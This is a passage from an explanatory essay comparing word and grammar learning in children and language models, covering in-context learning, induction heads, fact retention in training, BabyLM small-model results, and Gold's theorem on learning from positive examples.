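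Real conversation usually gives weaker clues to a word's meaning. For *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* (2011), Medina, Snedeker and colleagues filmed parents talking to their infants and cut the films into 40-second clips. They muted the sound, put a beep or nonsense word wherever the parent had said a particular word, and asked adults to guess it. About 90 per cent of the clips gave viewers very little help, but 7 per cent made the word fairly obvious. At that rate, a child who heard a word 40 times would get about three clear examples. Muting the clips also removed the rest of the sentence, which can help an older child a great deal but helps a beginner less.

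The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that people gradually tally all the possible meanings of a word. Participants seemed to settle on one meaning and keep it until something contradicted it, without remembering the alternatives. John Trueswell and colleagues named this strategy "propose but verify" in 2013. In their experiments, adults who had guessed wrong did no better than chance the next time the word came up, even though the correct object had been in view both times. If they had been keeping a tally, having seen the object with the word before should have helped them.

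The babies could also have succeeded by remembering one guess per word. With only two objects on the screen, a baby who did this would be right about half the time at first, and could improve by replacing the guesses that failed. A learner might also combine repeated experience with an understanding of other people. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) built a computer model that uses many situations to work out both what speakers intended to talk about and what their words mean at the same time, using its guesses about each to help with the other.

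In all these accounts, a child can learn a lot about a word from a single very clear moment. The accounts differ over what the unclear moments contribute, and none requires the child to finish learning the word right then.

Forgetting between encounters with a new word may even help children learn it. Vlach and Sandhofer describe an earlier experiment in which children saw several objects with the same new name, either one straight after another or 30 seconds apart. Three minutes later, the children who had seen the objects 30 seconds apart were better at applying the name to new objects. Vlach and Sandhofer suggest that children recall the objects' shared features each time they see another one, and forget the incidental features.

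### How much one example teaches

Preschoolers can often tell from one example which object a speaker means, and they sometimes remember its name for weeks. Two-year-olds can also identify the object, but they usually need help to remember its name that long. There is little evidence that children of any age learn the full meaning of a word all at once. Samuelson and McMurray describe learning a word as a slow process of working out what kinds of things it refers to.

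How much a child learns from one example also depends on what she already knows. In the chromium experiment, children who knew only one or two colour words did as well as those who knew nine or more. But Carey and Bartlett mention a 1978 study by Mabel Rice of 11 children of about the same age who knew none. These children needed 85 attempts on average to learn to say "red" when Rice pointed at red things. Seven of them then took an average of 430 attempts to learn to tell "red" from "green", and the other four still could not do it after 1,000 attempts over several weeks. A child who has already worked out that some words are about colour can learn something about "chromium" while fetching a tray, but these children needed hundreds of examples to work that out.

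Children therefore learn from a few examples mainly when they are adding a word to a vocabulary they already have. They may have needed more examples to build that vocabulary.

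## How language models learn from one or a few examples

Suppose someone types into a chatbot, "A morpet is a coat with pockets for snacks. Use the word in a sentence." The chatbot might answer, "He wore his morpet to the cinema and ate raisins all through the film." It has learned to use the word from one definition, but its weights haven't changed. So if the person asks about morpets in a new conversation the next day, the chatbot won't have the definition.

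Learning about morpets from a prompt is in-context learning. A developer could instead train the model on text about morpets, changing its weights so that what it learned could last beyond the conversation. A model can learn quickly from a prompt but slowly through training, so the claim that models can't learn from a few examples needs to be tested separately for each.

Current models routinely learn new words from a prompt. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could use an invented word sensibly after reading its definition.

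### How a model uses what it has just read

Today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that contains many components called attention heads. At each token, an attention head picks out some of the earlier tokens and passes on information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two such heads can together continue a pattern that has appeared only once before.

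One of their examples is the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursleys" keeps coming back. The software cuts the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name comes up again, the two heads work like this:

1. A head in an early layer of the network has already attached to each token a record of the token before it. The first "leys" therefore carries a record of "urs".
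2. When the text reaches "urs" again, a head in a later layer searches for a token that carries a record of "urs", and finds "leys".
3. The later head raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

Olsson and colleagues call the later head an induction head. It can also make predictions worse. The paragraph mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" once they had induction heads, because they predicted another "Dursley".

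The rule works for any tokens, so it applies to "morpet" as well as to "Dursley". But a model that only repeats "morpet" in the right place hasn't learned that a morpet is a coat. Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical, and that this looser matching may account for most in-context learning.

Their evidence is strongest for small models. In the simplest ones, almost all in-context learning disappeared when they removed the induction heads. They didn't run that test on large models, where their main evidence is that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a removal test on somewhat larger models, which had to predict artificial sequences of tokens. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better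 than chance without their induction heads, but did almost as well as before when the researchers removed the same number of other heads instead. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so larger models may have other ways to learn from a prompt.

The improvement happens suddenly during training. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference in loss was under 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about one and a half times the probability at the later position.

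### Why ordinary text produces this ability

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token, so it is not obvious why the model should become good at learning from a prompt. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) looked for the cause in the training data. The model saw eight handwritten characters, drawn from many alphabets and each labelled with a number, and had to label a ninth. To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters the model had never seen and reassigned the labels in every sequence, so the model could not rely on labels it had memorized.

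Models learned from context only if the characters in their training data appeared in bursts and many of them were rare. Words in ordinary text follow the same pattern. The word "rhubarb" may be missing from a thousand pages and then appear nine times in one recipe. A model meets such a word so seldom that it gains much more from using the earlier lines of the recipe than from memorising the word. In-context learning was also stronger when a character's label varied between sequences, much as the meaning of "bank" varies between texts.

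The same changes usually made models worse at storing labels in their weights. Models did well at both only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in a natural language. In English, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Even then, the models stored labels only for the common characters.

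These experiments used pictures, so they show what could produce the ability in a model trained on text but don't prove that it does. The design of the network also mattered, since older kinds of network never learned from context, even with the same data. Chan and colleagues wonder whether uneven experience also helps infants become fast learners. Toddlers do hear words in bursts, such as many uses of "bath" in the half hour around bath time.

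### New words from a child's share of text

A model trained on as much language as a child hears might never develop in-context learning. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition's organisers considered testing its small models on some tasks by prompting alone, without first training them on each task. They dropped the idea because robust in-context learning did not emerge from so little data. The paper cites work by Olsson and colleagues in which induction heads took 2.5 to 5 billion tokens to form. Models in the competition could be trained on at most a billion words, counting repeats. Even a child who heard 12 million words a year would need well over a century to reach 2.5 billion tokens.

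But that figure is for particular models, and a network's design can change it. Olsson and colleagues made induction heads form earlier with a small change to how attention works, while *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay them.

Changing the training exercises can help too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, gave small models thousands of exercises in learning a word. Each exercise contained five sentences that used the same uncommon word, such as "ski", with a placeholder replacing the word. One sentence might say that Susie learned to do it last winter, and another that people do it on snowy mountains. The model had to predict the sentences token by token. Every exercise used the same placeholder, so the model could not store a meaning for it and had to work out each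 word from the sentences in that exercise.

Wang and colleagues then tested the models on words kept out of training. Each model received four example sentences for each of four words, and had to pick which word belonged in a further sentence. Guessing would give 25 per cent. A model trained on 5.8 million tokens of speech to children scored 72 per cent. Meta's Llama-3 8B, trained on far more text, scored 71 per cent.

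But a model can do well on this test without learning much about a word, because sentences about the same topic, such as snow, probably belong together. Wang and colleagues therefore gave Llama a test with unrelated sentences, in which it had to tell from one example whether a new word was, for example, a noun or a verb. Llama scored 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and 83 per cent after practice on the word-learning exercises. The practice changed only how Llama represented the placeholder and the marker between sentences, so Llama must already have had the rest of the ability.

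Llama also wrote definitions. In one example, a collector inspects an antique watch and sighs that it is a "____", to the seller's disappointment. Llama defined the missing word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". The word was "swiz", which means a deception or trick.

The small model is evidence that a child-sized amount of text can be enough for learning new words from a few sentences, at least in a narrow test. Its training was much less childlike than its data, since it involved thousands of five-sentence drills with the key word missing, which no parent gives a toddler. The model also retained nothing after each test, like the two-year-olds who could find the roke but not remember it.

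### What it takes to store a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied what one exposure does to a model's weights. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, to the ordinary text. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in the same words, and some ten times in different words.

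Each exposure immediately made the model better at completing sentences about the invented fact, but the gain faded as training moved on to other text. A model therefore learns from one example by updating its weights, but it keeps little of what it learned unless it sees the fact again before the gain has faded. Repeating one passage ten times produced larger gains than showing the model ten paraphrases, but the model forgot the repeated passage faster, and by the end the gains were about equal.

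Language models tend to learn facts less well when those facts rarely recur in their training text. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted how often the two terms of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer, appeared in the same sentence. On multiple-choice questions, the models got 79 to 89 per cent right when the terms had appeared together at least 1,024 times, and 26 to 33 per cent when they had appeared together less often. The second group includes facts that appeared anywhere from once to a thousand times, so these results do not mean that a model needs 1,024 examples. Larger models did better on the rarer facts.

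Chang and colleagues found that more training did not make OLMo learn facts faster. A version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure to a fact than one trained on about 170 billion. This agrees with Frank's finding that children, unlike language models, get faster at learning words.

A model can also learn to recite a repeated fact without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some models, they used a single biography of each person, with the facts always in the same order. They then trained these models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. The models could recite the biographies but got almost none of the answers right, and neither larger models nor longer training solved the problem. Accuracy rose sharply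 when each biography appeared in several wordings or with its sentences shuffled.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a likely reason in the models' internal activity. A model that had seen several wordings linked a person's birthplace to the person's name, which is what a question provides, whereas a model that had seen only one wording linked it to all the words before it together. Children get this variety without anyone planning it, because people talk about the dog both at breakfast and in the park.

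A model must also keep old facts while it learns new ones, which researchers call continual learning. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. In one version, the model saw the same statement of each fact in two formats. In the other, it saw 24 varied examples for each fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After all twenty facts, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46 per cent for the model trained on varied examples.

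In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, varying each stage separately. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model still answered correctly.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

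The training on the first fact made no clear difference to whether it survived. Repetitive training on the later facts did the damage.

The models partly retained some of the facts they seemed to have forgotten. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact, the statement's log-probability typically still kept about 69 per cent of its original rise. Similarly, some of the children in the chromium experiment seemed sure that olive had its own name but couldn't produce it.

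### Reading a fact and training on it

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of learning by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through further training. One set of facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In training, her name always came before the description. In the test, the model had to supply the name from the description.

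The trained model got almost every answer wrong. It kept choosing other celebrities, whose names had appeared at the end of sentences in its training data. When its prompt contained all the facts, the model got almost every answer right.

The advantage of the prompt was smaller for nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Training also worked better when the facts supported one another. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can also infer from the wings that eagles are birds. Neither method did well when the model had to draw conclusions about a category from a single fact.

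Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to combine the two methods. They put the facts in a prompt, had a model write rephrasings of them and conclusions that follow from them, and added these to the training text. Training on the expanded text often worked better than leaving the original facts in the prompt. So a model may need many varied examples of a fact in training, but it can write them itself after reading the fact once.

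### Which words come first

The number of examples also affects the order in which models learn words. Fyshe's lists of first words come from *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021), which followed 611 common words through the training of four models. Chang and Bergen counted a word as learned when the model had made half of its eventual progress in predicting that word. For children, they used parents' reports of when their child first said each word.

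| | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Among the first words | a, and, for, he, the, to, you | baby, ball, daddy, hi, moo, shoe, yum |
| Among the last words | giraffe, glue, pancake, yum, zebra | basement, country, if, which, would |

Chang and Bergen found that word frequency alone accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in when language models learned a word, but only about 1 per cent in children. Children say "if" late, although it is one of the most common words in speech to them. They start with greetings, noises, and names for people and things they can see or hold. "Yum" is among the first words children learn and among the last that models learn. Even after allowing for frequency, children learned words for concrete things earlier, but concreteness made no significant difference to when models learned a word.

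Part of the contrast arises because the models trained on books and Wikipedia, where "yum" is rare. The measures also differ. The models only had to predict words, while the children had to say them, and a child who understands "if" may have no reason to say it yet. Even so, the very large difference in the effect of frequency suggests that children learn about words from more than the surrounding words. For example, hearing "yum" once while eating a biscuit can make its meaning quite clear.

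### Do models need more examples than children?

A trained language model can use a new word after one definition in its prompt, as a preschooler might after hearing one. The model needed an enormous amount of training text to gain this ability, but the preschooler also had to learn a great deal of language first. The claim that children learn from a few examples and models do not is therefore wrong about learning from a prompt.

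The claim is more plausible for lasting memory. Some preschoolers could still pick out the koba after a month, while a model loses most of what it gains from a single passage in pretraining. But the children who remembered best had a lot of help, whereas OLMo was trained on each invented passage within a large batch of unrelated text. None of these experiments gave children and models the same word, the same number of examples and the same delay, so they can't show how much better children are at remembering.

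Children can also turn quick learning into lasting learning, which models can't do on their own. Chan and colleagues compare a model's context to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that holds recent associations, and its weights to the cortex, which learns gradually. A child who learns a word on Monday can still know it on Friday. A prompt does not change a model's weights, so for a model to remember a new word, someone has to train it on the word or build software that saves a note and adds it to the next prompt.

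## How much language each learner needs

By age 13, a child in an English-speaking family has heard roughly 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a family of language models released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 150,000 tokens for each word the child has heard.

The ratio is a little smaller when counted in words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so Llama's training text is about 11 trillion words long. A child who hears a million words a month would need more than 900,000 years to hear that many.

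The figure for children is a rough middle estimate. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates an upper limit of about a million words a month, and a lower limit of about 100,000 for children who hear little speech. Reading two or three books a week adds about ten million words a year. The last column of the table shows Llama's 15 trillion tokens divided by Frank's estimates.

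| Person | Low estimate | High estimate | Llama 3.1 tokens for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 6 million words | 60 million words | 250,000 to 2.5 million |
| Twenty-year-old | 30 million words | 400 million words, including reading | 37,500 to 500,000 |

Children at the low end hear about a tenth as much language as children at the high end, but they still learn to talk. Frank adds that these children can also learn the rules of a new board game at school.

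These numbers measure how much language each learner gets, which may be far more than it needs. In 2022, DeepMind researchers calculated that a fixed amount of computing produces the best model with roughly 20 training tokens per weight. The smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion weights, so the rule suggests about 160 billion tokens. Meta used more than 90 times as many, because extra text keeps improving a small model, and a small model costs less to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a similar reason why developers of today's leading models use up to 100 times as many tokens as the rule suggests.

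GPT-2, an older model, gives a better idea of how much text a model needs to learn fluent English. In 2019 it could write grammatical paragraphs, though they tended to drift off topic. Patel and Han estimate that its training collection of web pages contained only about 9 billion tokens, and GPT-2 went through them several times. Not counting the repeats, that is still about 90 times what a 13-year-old has heard, but far less than 150,000 times.

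### An uneven comparison

Frank suggests that children may need so little language partly because they also learn through sight, touch, taste and the other senses. A child can hear the word "lemon" while sucking one, for example. Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest models get from text. Much of that visual data is repetitive, though, such as views of the same kitchen from slightly different angles. Blind children also learn to talk, although their first words tend to come later, so sight alone can't explain how children learn from so few words.

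Frank's other explanations are that children hear much of their language in social conversations, and that evolution may have prepared infants' brains to learn quickly about objects and people.

Children may also do more with each word. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain why their competition for small models limits text but not computation: by some estimates, the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain has available. If so, a child learns from less language but can process it more.

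The two learners also end up knowing very different things. Llama 3.1 can write computer programs and answer questions about tax law in several languages, and much of its training text covers subjects no five-year-old has heard of. In 2021, Yian Zhang and colleagues compared versions of one kind of model trained on between a million and about 30 billion words. The models learned most of the features of grammar and meaning in the tests from 10 to 100 million words, but they needed far more text to learn everyday knowledge about the world.

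Grammar therefore seems to account for only a small part of the gap. Models' greater knowledge does not fully explain the rest. A well-read 20-year-old has encountered at most 400 million words but knows a great deal about the world, and learned much of that from experience rather than reading.

Differences in testing also make the comparison harder. Frank notes that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help, but give models complicated tasks in text alone. He also wrote in 2023 that models trained on as much language as a human receives could produce only incoherent text and could not learn from a prompt. The small model that Wang and colleagues trained on speech to children has since learned new words from a few sentences, at least after thousands of practice exercises.

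### Training on a child's ration

The most direct way to find out how much text a model needs to learn grammar is to train one on about as much language as a child hears. Teams in the BabyLM Challenge have done this since 2023, using no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The largest collection of text supplied by the organisers includes about 28 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 22 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest comes from adult conversation and Simple English Wikipedia. Teams may use other text instead if they stay within the word limit.

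The usual grammar test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the faulty one, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. Individual adults agree with the answer key about 90 per cent of the time, and their pooled answers agree with it 96 per cent of the time.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, collected the scores of leading small models:

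| Model | What it learns to predict | Words in training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | Both hidden words and next words | 100 million | 86% |
| GPT-BERT | Both hidden words and next words | 10 million | 81% |
| ELC-BERT | Hidden words | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-2 design | Next words | 100 million | 75% |
| MiniBERTa | Hidden words | 10 million | 73% |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than the GPT-2 design did with 100 million. At least on this test, changing the method helped more than using ten times as much text.

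The main change was in the training exercise. In the sentence "The keys to the cupboard are on the table", a model that predicts the next word has to guess "are" from "The keys to the cupboard". Masked language modelling instead hides "are" and lets the model use the words on both sides of the gap. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, trains on both exercises. Hiding different words each time turns one sentence into several exercises, which may be why masking suits small collections of text.

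Changing the network also helped. In a standard network, each layer builds on the result of the layer below. In ELC-BERT, which won the first competition, each layer uses a weighted mixture of the results of all the layers below it. Both of the best text-only entries in 2025 started from GPT-BERT and made the exercises harder by hiding easily predicted words less often.

Adding pictures has not helped models so far. The organisers offered a track for models trained on text and images, mostly photographs with captions, but no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. In 2026 they merged that track into the text-only ones, along with a track for learning from a teacher model. These results are weak evidence about whether sight helps children, because few teams entered and a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for experiencing the object itself.

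The 2026 competition also has a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese, in which teams decide how to divide 100 million words among the three languages. The results could show whether methods that work for English also work for other languages.

### How childlike the small models are

Bazin and colleagues think the results from small models don't support the claim that children could learn grammar from what they hear, without an inborn capacity for language. Some researchers have cited these models as proof of that claim, and an 86 per cent score looks close to an adult's 90.

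One problem is that the models' training text differs from what children hear. When GPT-BERT won, only a third of its training text came from the BabyLM collection. Another third was educational web pages, and the rest was Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like writing. Speech to children made up about 10 per cent of the total. Cosmopedia was written by a large language model trained on far more text than any child hears, so GPT-BERT may have picked up some of what that model had learned while staying within the official word limit.

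Small models also read their text repeatedly. The organisers set no limit on repetition at first, reasoning that people can remember what they have heard and learn from it again. They have since capped it, in most cases at ten passes, partly because models that used more computing tended to win. Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each remark only once, and that nobody has justified treating a child's memories as equivalent to further passes.

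They also compare the models with children of about five, who, according to cited research, handle sentence structure much as adults do after hearing around 50 million words. The best model was trained on twice as many words, not counting repeats, and still fell short of that standard.

The shortfall is larger for the constructions that matter most in the debate about inborn grammar. PoSH-Bench tests these constructions, including how to turn a statement into a question. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent overall but barely beat guessing on questions. Training on 50 million words did not fix this. More text mostly helped models with constructions they already handled fairly well.

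GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia, although another comparison favoured a more childlike mixture. Bazin and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that children and models learn in different ways. Children might, for instance, respond to whether the speaker is their parent, which a transcript doesn't convey. The result may also be partly due to BLiMP, which uses many words that rarely come up in talk with toddlers.

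Bazin and colleagues conclude that current small models don't settle whether grammar can be learned from a child's share of language without built-in help. New methods have raised scores rapidly, which is a reason to expect further gains. A model that matched five-year-olds on the hard constructions after one pass through 50 million words of ordinary family talk would be much stronger evidence that grammar can be learned this way than a slightly higher BLiMP score.

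### Models trained on one child's life

BabyLM's text comes from thousands of speakers and writers, and no child has heard that mixture. Other researchers have instead trained models on recordings of what a single child saw or heard.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy in Australia wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1 per cent of his waking hours and contained around a quarter of a million words. The researchers paired frames from the video with transcripts of what people were saying at the time, and the model learned to represent matching frames and words similarly and mismatched ones differently.

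The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures from the boy's recordings. It chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web scored 67 per cent. When the pictures were photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, the model trained on the boy's recordings scored only 35 per cent, so it had only a limited ability to recognise a new ball or chair.

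This result shows that a small sample of one child's experience is enough for a simple learner to connect some words to things, without anyone labelling the pictures. The words were mostly names for visible things, such as "ball" and "crib", and the model learned little if any grammar. It also learned from transcripts in which the words were already separate, whereas a baby hears a continuous stream of sound.

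Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) started from sound in a much larger project, described in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*. They put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes with 17 infants and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day, for a median of 944 days. Families could ask the researchers to delete any recording, and had them remove 297 of about 1.18 million hours.

In *The Richness of Experience* (*Science*, November 2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues trained eight models, one for each child, on speech from eight of these homes. The transcripts held between 6 and 27 million words per child. At the top of that range, a child heard about ten million words a year, close to Frank's upper estimate.

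Each model started with random weights and went through its child's recordings in order, day by day:

1. One part of the network divided the sound into slices of 20 milliseconds and learned to sort them into 512 kinds. Nobody told it what the sounds of English were.
2. A second part learned to predict the next sound from the ones before it.
3. After each day's speech, the model went over samples of speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to come up. The researchers compare this replay to the way sleep strengthens memories.
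4. At the end of each week, the researchers tested the model on speech from the following week, which it had not yet heard.

The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds at least 15 times. They compared the results with 649 words from a standard checklist on which parents mark the words their child knows.

The model of a child called Coral in the study learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 speech sounds on the list, all but the rare sound in the middle of "measure". By the end of 24 months of recordings, it had also learned thousands of words, including nearly all of those on the checklist. The eight children's models reached milestones such as 10 or 50 per cent of the checklist at nearly the same ages as the children. The average difference was 22 days, ranging from 15 to 56 days for individual children.

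These models had no teacher, labels or corrections, so the study is evidence that a learner can find the words in everyday speech without that help. However, the parents had chosen what to say, and the transcripts preserved any short sentences and repetition they used with their babies, so the models may have benefited from that selection.

The match in timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers adjusted each model to its child. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the model updated its weights, and the age at which the child knew half the checklist to set when the model's word learning sped up. They also chose the amount of replay that gave the closest match. A model tuned this way was bound to reach half the checklist at about the right age. Two other results are better evidence: the same design worked in eight homes, and the models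 learned nouns in an order close to the children's.

Some of the curves are also estimates. After 16 months, parents no longer reported which words their children understood, so the researchers extended each child's curve from there. For three children with fewer recordings, they extended the model's curve as well.

The models heard much cleaner speech than the children did. To get rid of noise and echoes, the researchers had software read the transcripts aloud in a mixture of eight women's voices, one of them matched to the child's mother. This also removed people talking over each other and the sing-song tone adults use with babies, a tone that may help with learning.

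The biggest limit is that "learned" meant different things for the model and for Coral. Coral's model could predict the rest of "spoon" after hearing the start of the word in a sentence, but it had never seen a spoon and could not connect the sound to one. The checklist recorded whether Coral understood the word. A baby who knows the sound of a word still has to work out what it means, as Quine's linguist did with "gavagai".

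Raviv and colleagues also tested how much speech Coral's model needed. With a tenth of the daily speech, a little under an hour, it had learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With 30 per cent it had learned 80 of them, and with 70 per cent it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all the speech. Reducing the speech affected rare words more, and with half the daily speech the model learned only 19 per cent of the full vocabulary.

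Real children learn to talk from about a tenth of Coral's speech, or a million words a year, which is close to Frank's lower estimate for children. The model's failure with that amount therefore doesn't show that humans need more. If anything, it suggests that a child learns more from each hour of speech than this model does, perhaps because the child can also see what people are talking about.

The model needed a lot of repetition too. It learned very little from one pass through the recordings, or even from five. It did well with about 25 to 30 passes a day, one through the new speech and the rest through samples of earlier speech. At 25 passes, ten million words a year become 250 million words of practice. Brains do replay recent experiences during sleep, but nobody knows whether a baby's brain replays the day's conversation anywhere near that many times.

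### Whether large models are getting by on less text

Small models have become better at learning from limited text. The largest models have also improved quickly, but it is harder to tell whether they now learn more from each word.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If a model typically gave the right token a probability of 40 per cent, a year at the old rate would raise that to about 41 per cent, and a year at the new rate to about 47 per cent.

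A model can reach a lower loss because it learns more from the same text, or because its developer used more text, more computing or a larger network. OpenAI's chart plots loss by date, so it doesn't show which of these lowered the loss. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against the computing used in training, but that wouldn't show data efficiency either, because it would leave out the number of tokens. Kaplan published a similar curve in December 2026 for Anthropic's models, whose loss has also fallen over time.

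The sudden improvement may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the improvement came partly from better methods and partly from a larger training run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which could affect the comparison between older and newer models.

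Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of better training text and better model designs. They trained small models using different combinations of published model-building methods and public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better text reduced the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

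Those large savings are in computing, but a small model that needs less computing usually also reads fewer tokens, so it does learn more from each one. However, much of the improvement in the text came from collecting far more of it and keeping the most useful parts, which a young child can't do with speech. The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers could start from scrapes of the whole web and select pages with a program trained to predict which ones would improve a model.

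Patel and Han also doubt that such careful selection matters as much for the largest models. Strict filtering leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. They say large models can take in hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 200 trillion would have seen two million tokens for every word a 13-year-old has heard, so the gap between models and children may be growing even as training methods improve.

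A shortage of text could change this. Frank suggested in 2023 that developers who ran out of good text might turn to learning methods closer to children's. Developers can also have models write new training text, which Patel and Han say the leading laboratories already do widely. Patel and Han's experiment did not test how far this can extend a fixed supply of human writing.

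## How much teaching and correction children get

Researchers who have studied recordings of families at home have found that parents seldom correct grammar, though most parents would probably say that they both teach their children language and correct their mistakes. The finding challenges part of the second step of the argument from guided learning, which is that children might learn language from so few words because adults teach and correct them.

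If children are rarely corrected, it is hard to see how they ever stop making certain mistakes. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* gives the example of "donate". A child hears both "I gave the hat to her" and "I gave her the hat", and could reasonably conclude that other verbs of giving work both ways. But while "I donated a hat to the shop" is fine, "I donated the shop a hat" is not. The child won't hear anyone say the faulty sentence, but that doesn't show it is wrong, because she won't hear countless good sentences either. She could learn that it is wrong from negative evidence, which is information that a particular expression is not part of the language, such as a parent saying "We don't say it like that".

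### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that, for some families of languages, no learner can work out which one it is hearing from correct sentences alone. One of his aims was to model how children learn, as *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) explains, since the people around a child mostly utter correct sentences and give few examples of incorrect ones. His model works like this:

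- A language is a set of sentences.
- The learner hears an endless stream of sentences from one language. They can come in any order and with any number of repeats, but every sentence in the language comes up at least once.
- After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. Nobody tells it whether the guess is right.
- The learner succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it again. It doesn't need to know that it has succeeded.

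To learn a whole family of languages, the learner must succeed with every language in the family and every possible stream.

Imagine some languages that people use only to praise cake. Language 1 allows at most one "very", so it has two sentences, "The cake is good" and "The cake is very good". Language 2 also has "The cake is very very good", Language 3 allows up to three, and so on. Another language, Endless, has no limit. It is the only infinite language, and it contains all the others.

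Suppose someone claims to have a learner that can learn all these languages. A speaker can defeat it as follows:

1. The speaker repeats the two sentences of Language 1 until the learner guesses Language 1. The learner has to do so eventually, or it would fail to learn Language 1.
2. The speaker adds "The cake is very very good" and repeats the three sentences of Language 2 until the learner guesses Language 2.
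3. The speaker does the same with Language 3, then Language 4, and so on forever.

The learner should settle on Endless, because the whole stream includes every sentence of Endless, but it keeps changing its guess. A learner that guessed Endless from the start would be wrong if the language were any of the numbered ones, and nothing it heard would reveal the mistake. A child who thinks "I donated the shop a hat" is correct has the same problem.

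Negative evidence removes the difficulty, as long as people eventually reject every sentence outside the language. The learner can guess Endless until someone rejects a sentence, and from then on guess the largest language that excludes every sentence rejected so far.

### Why children may escape the problem

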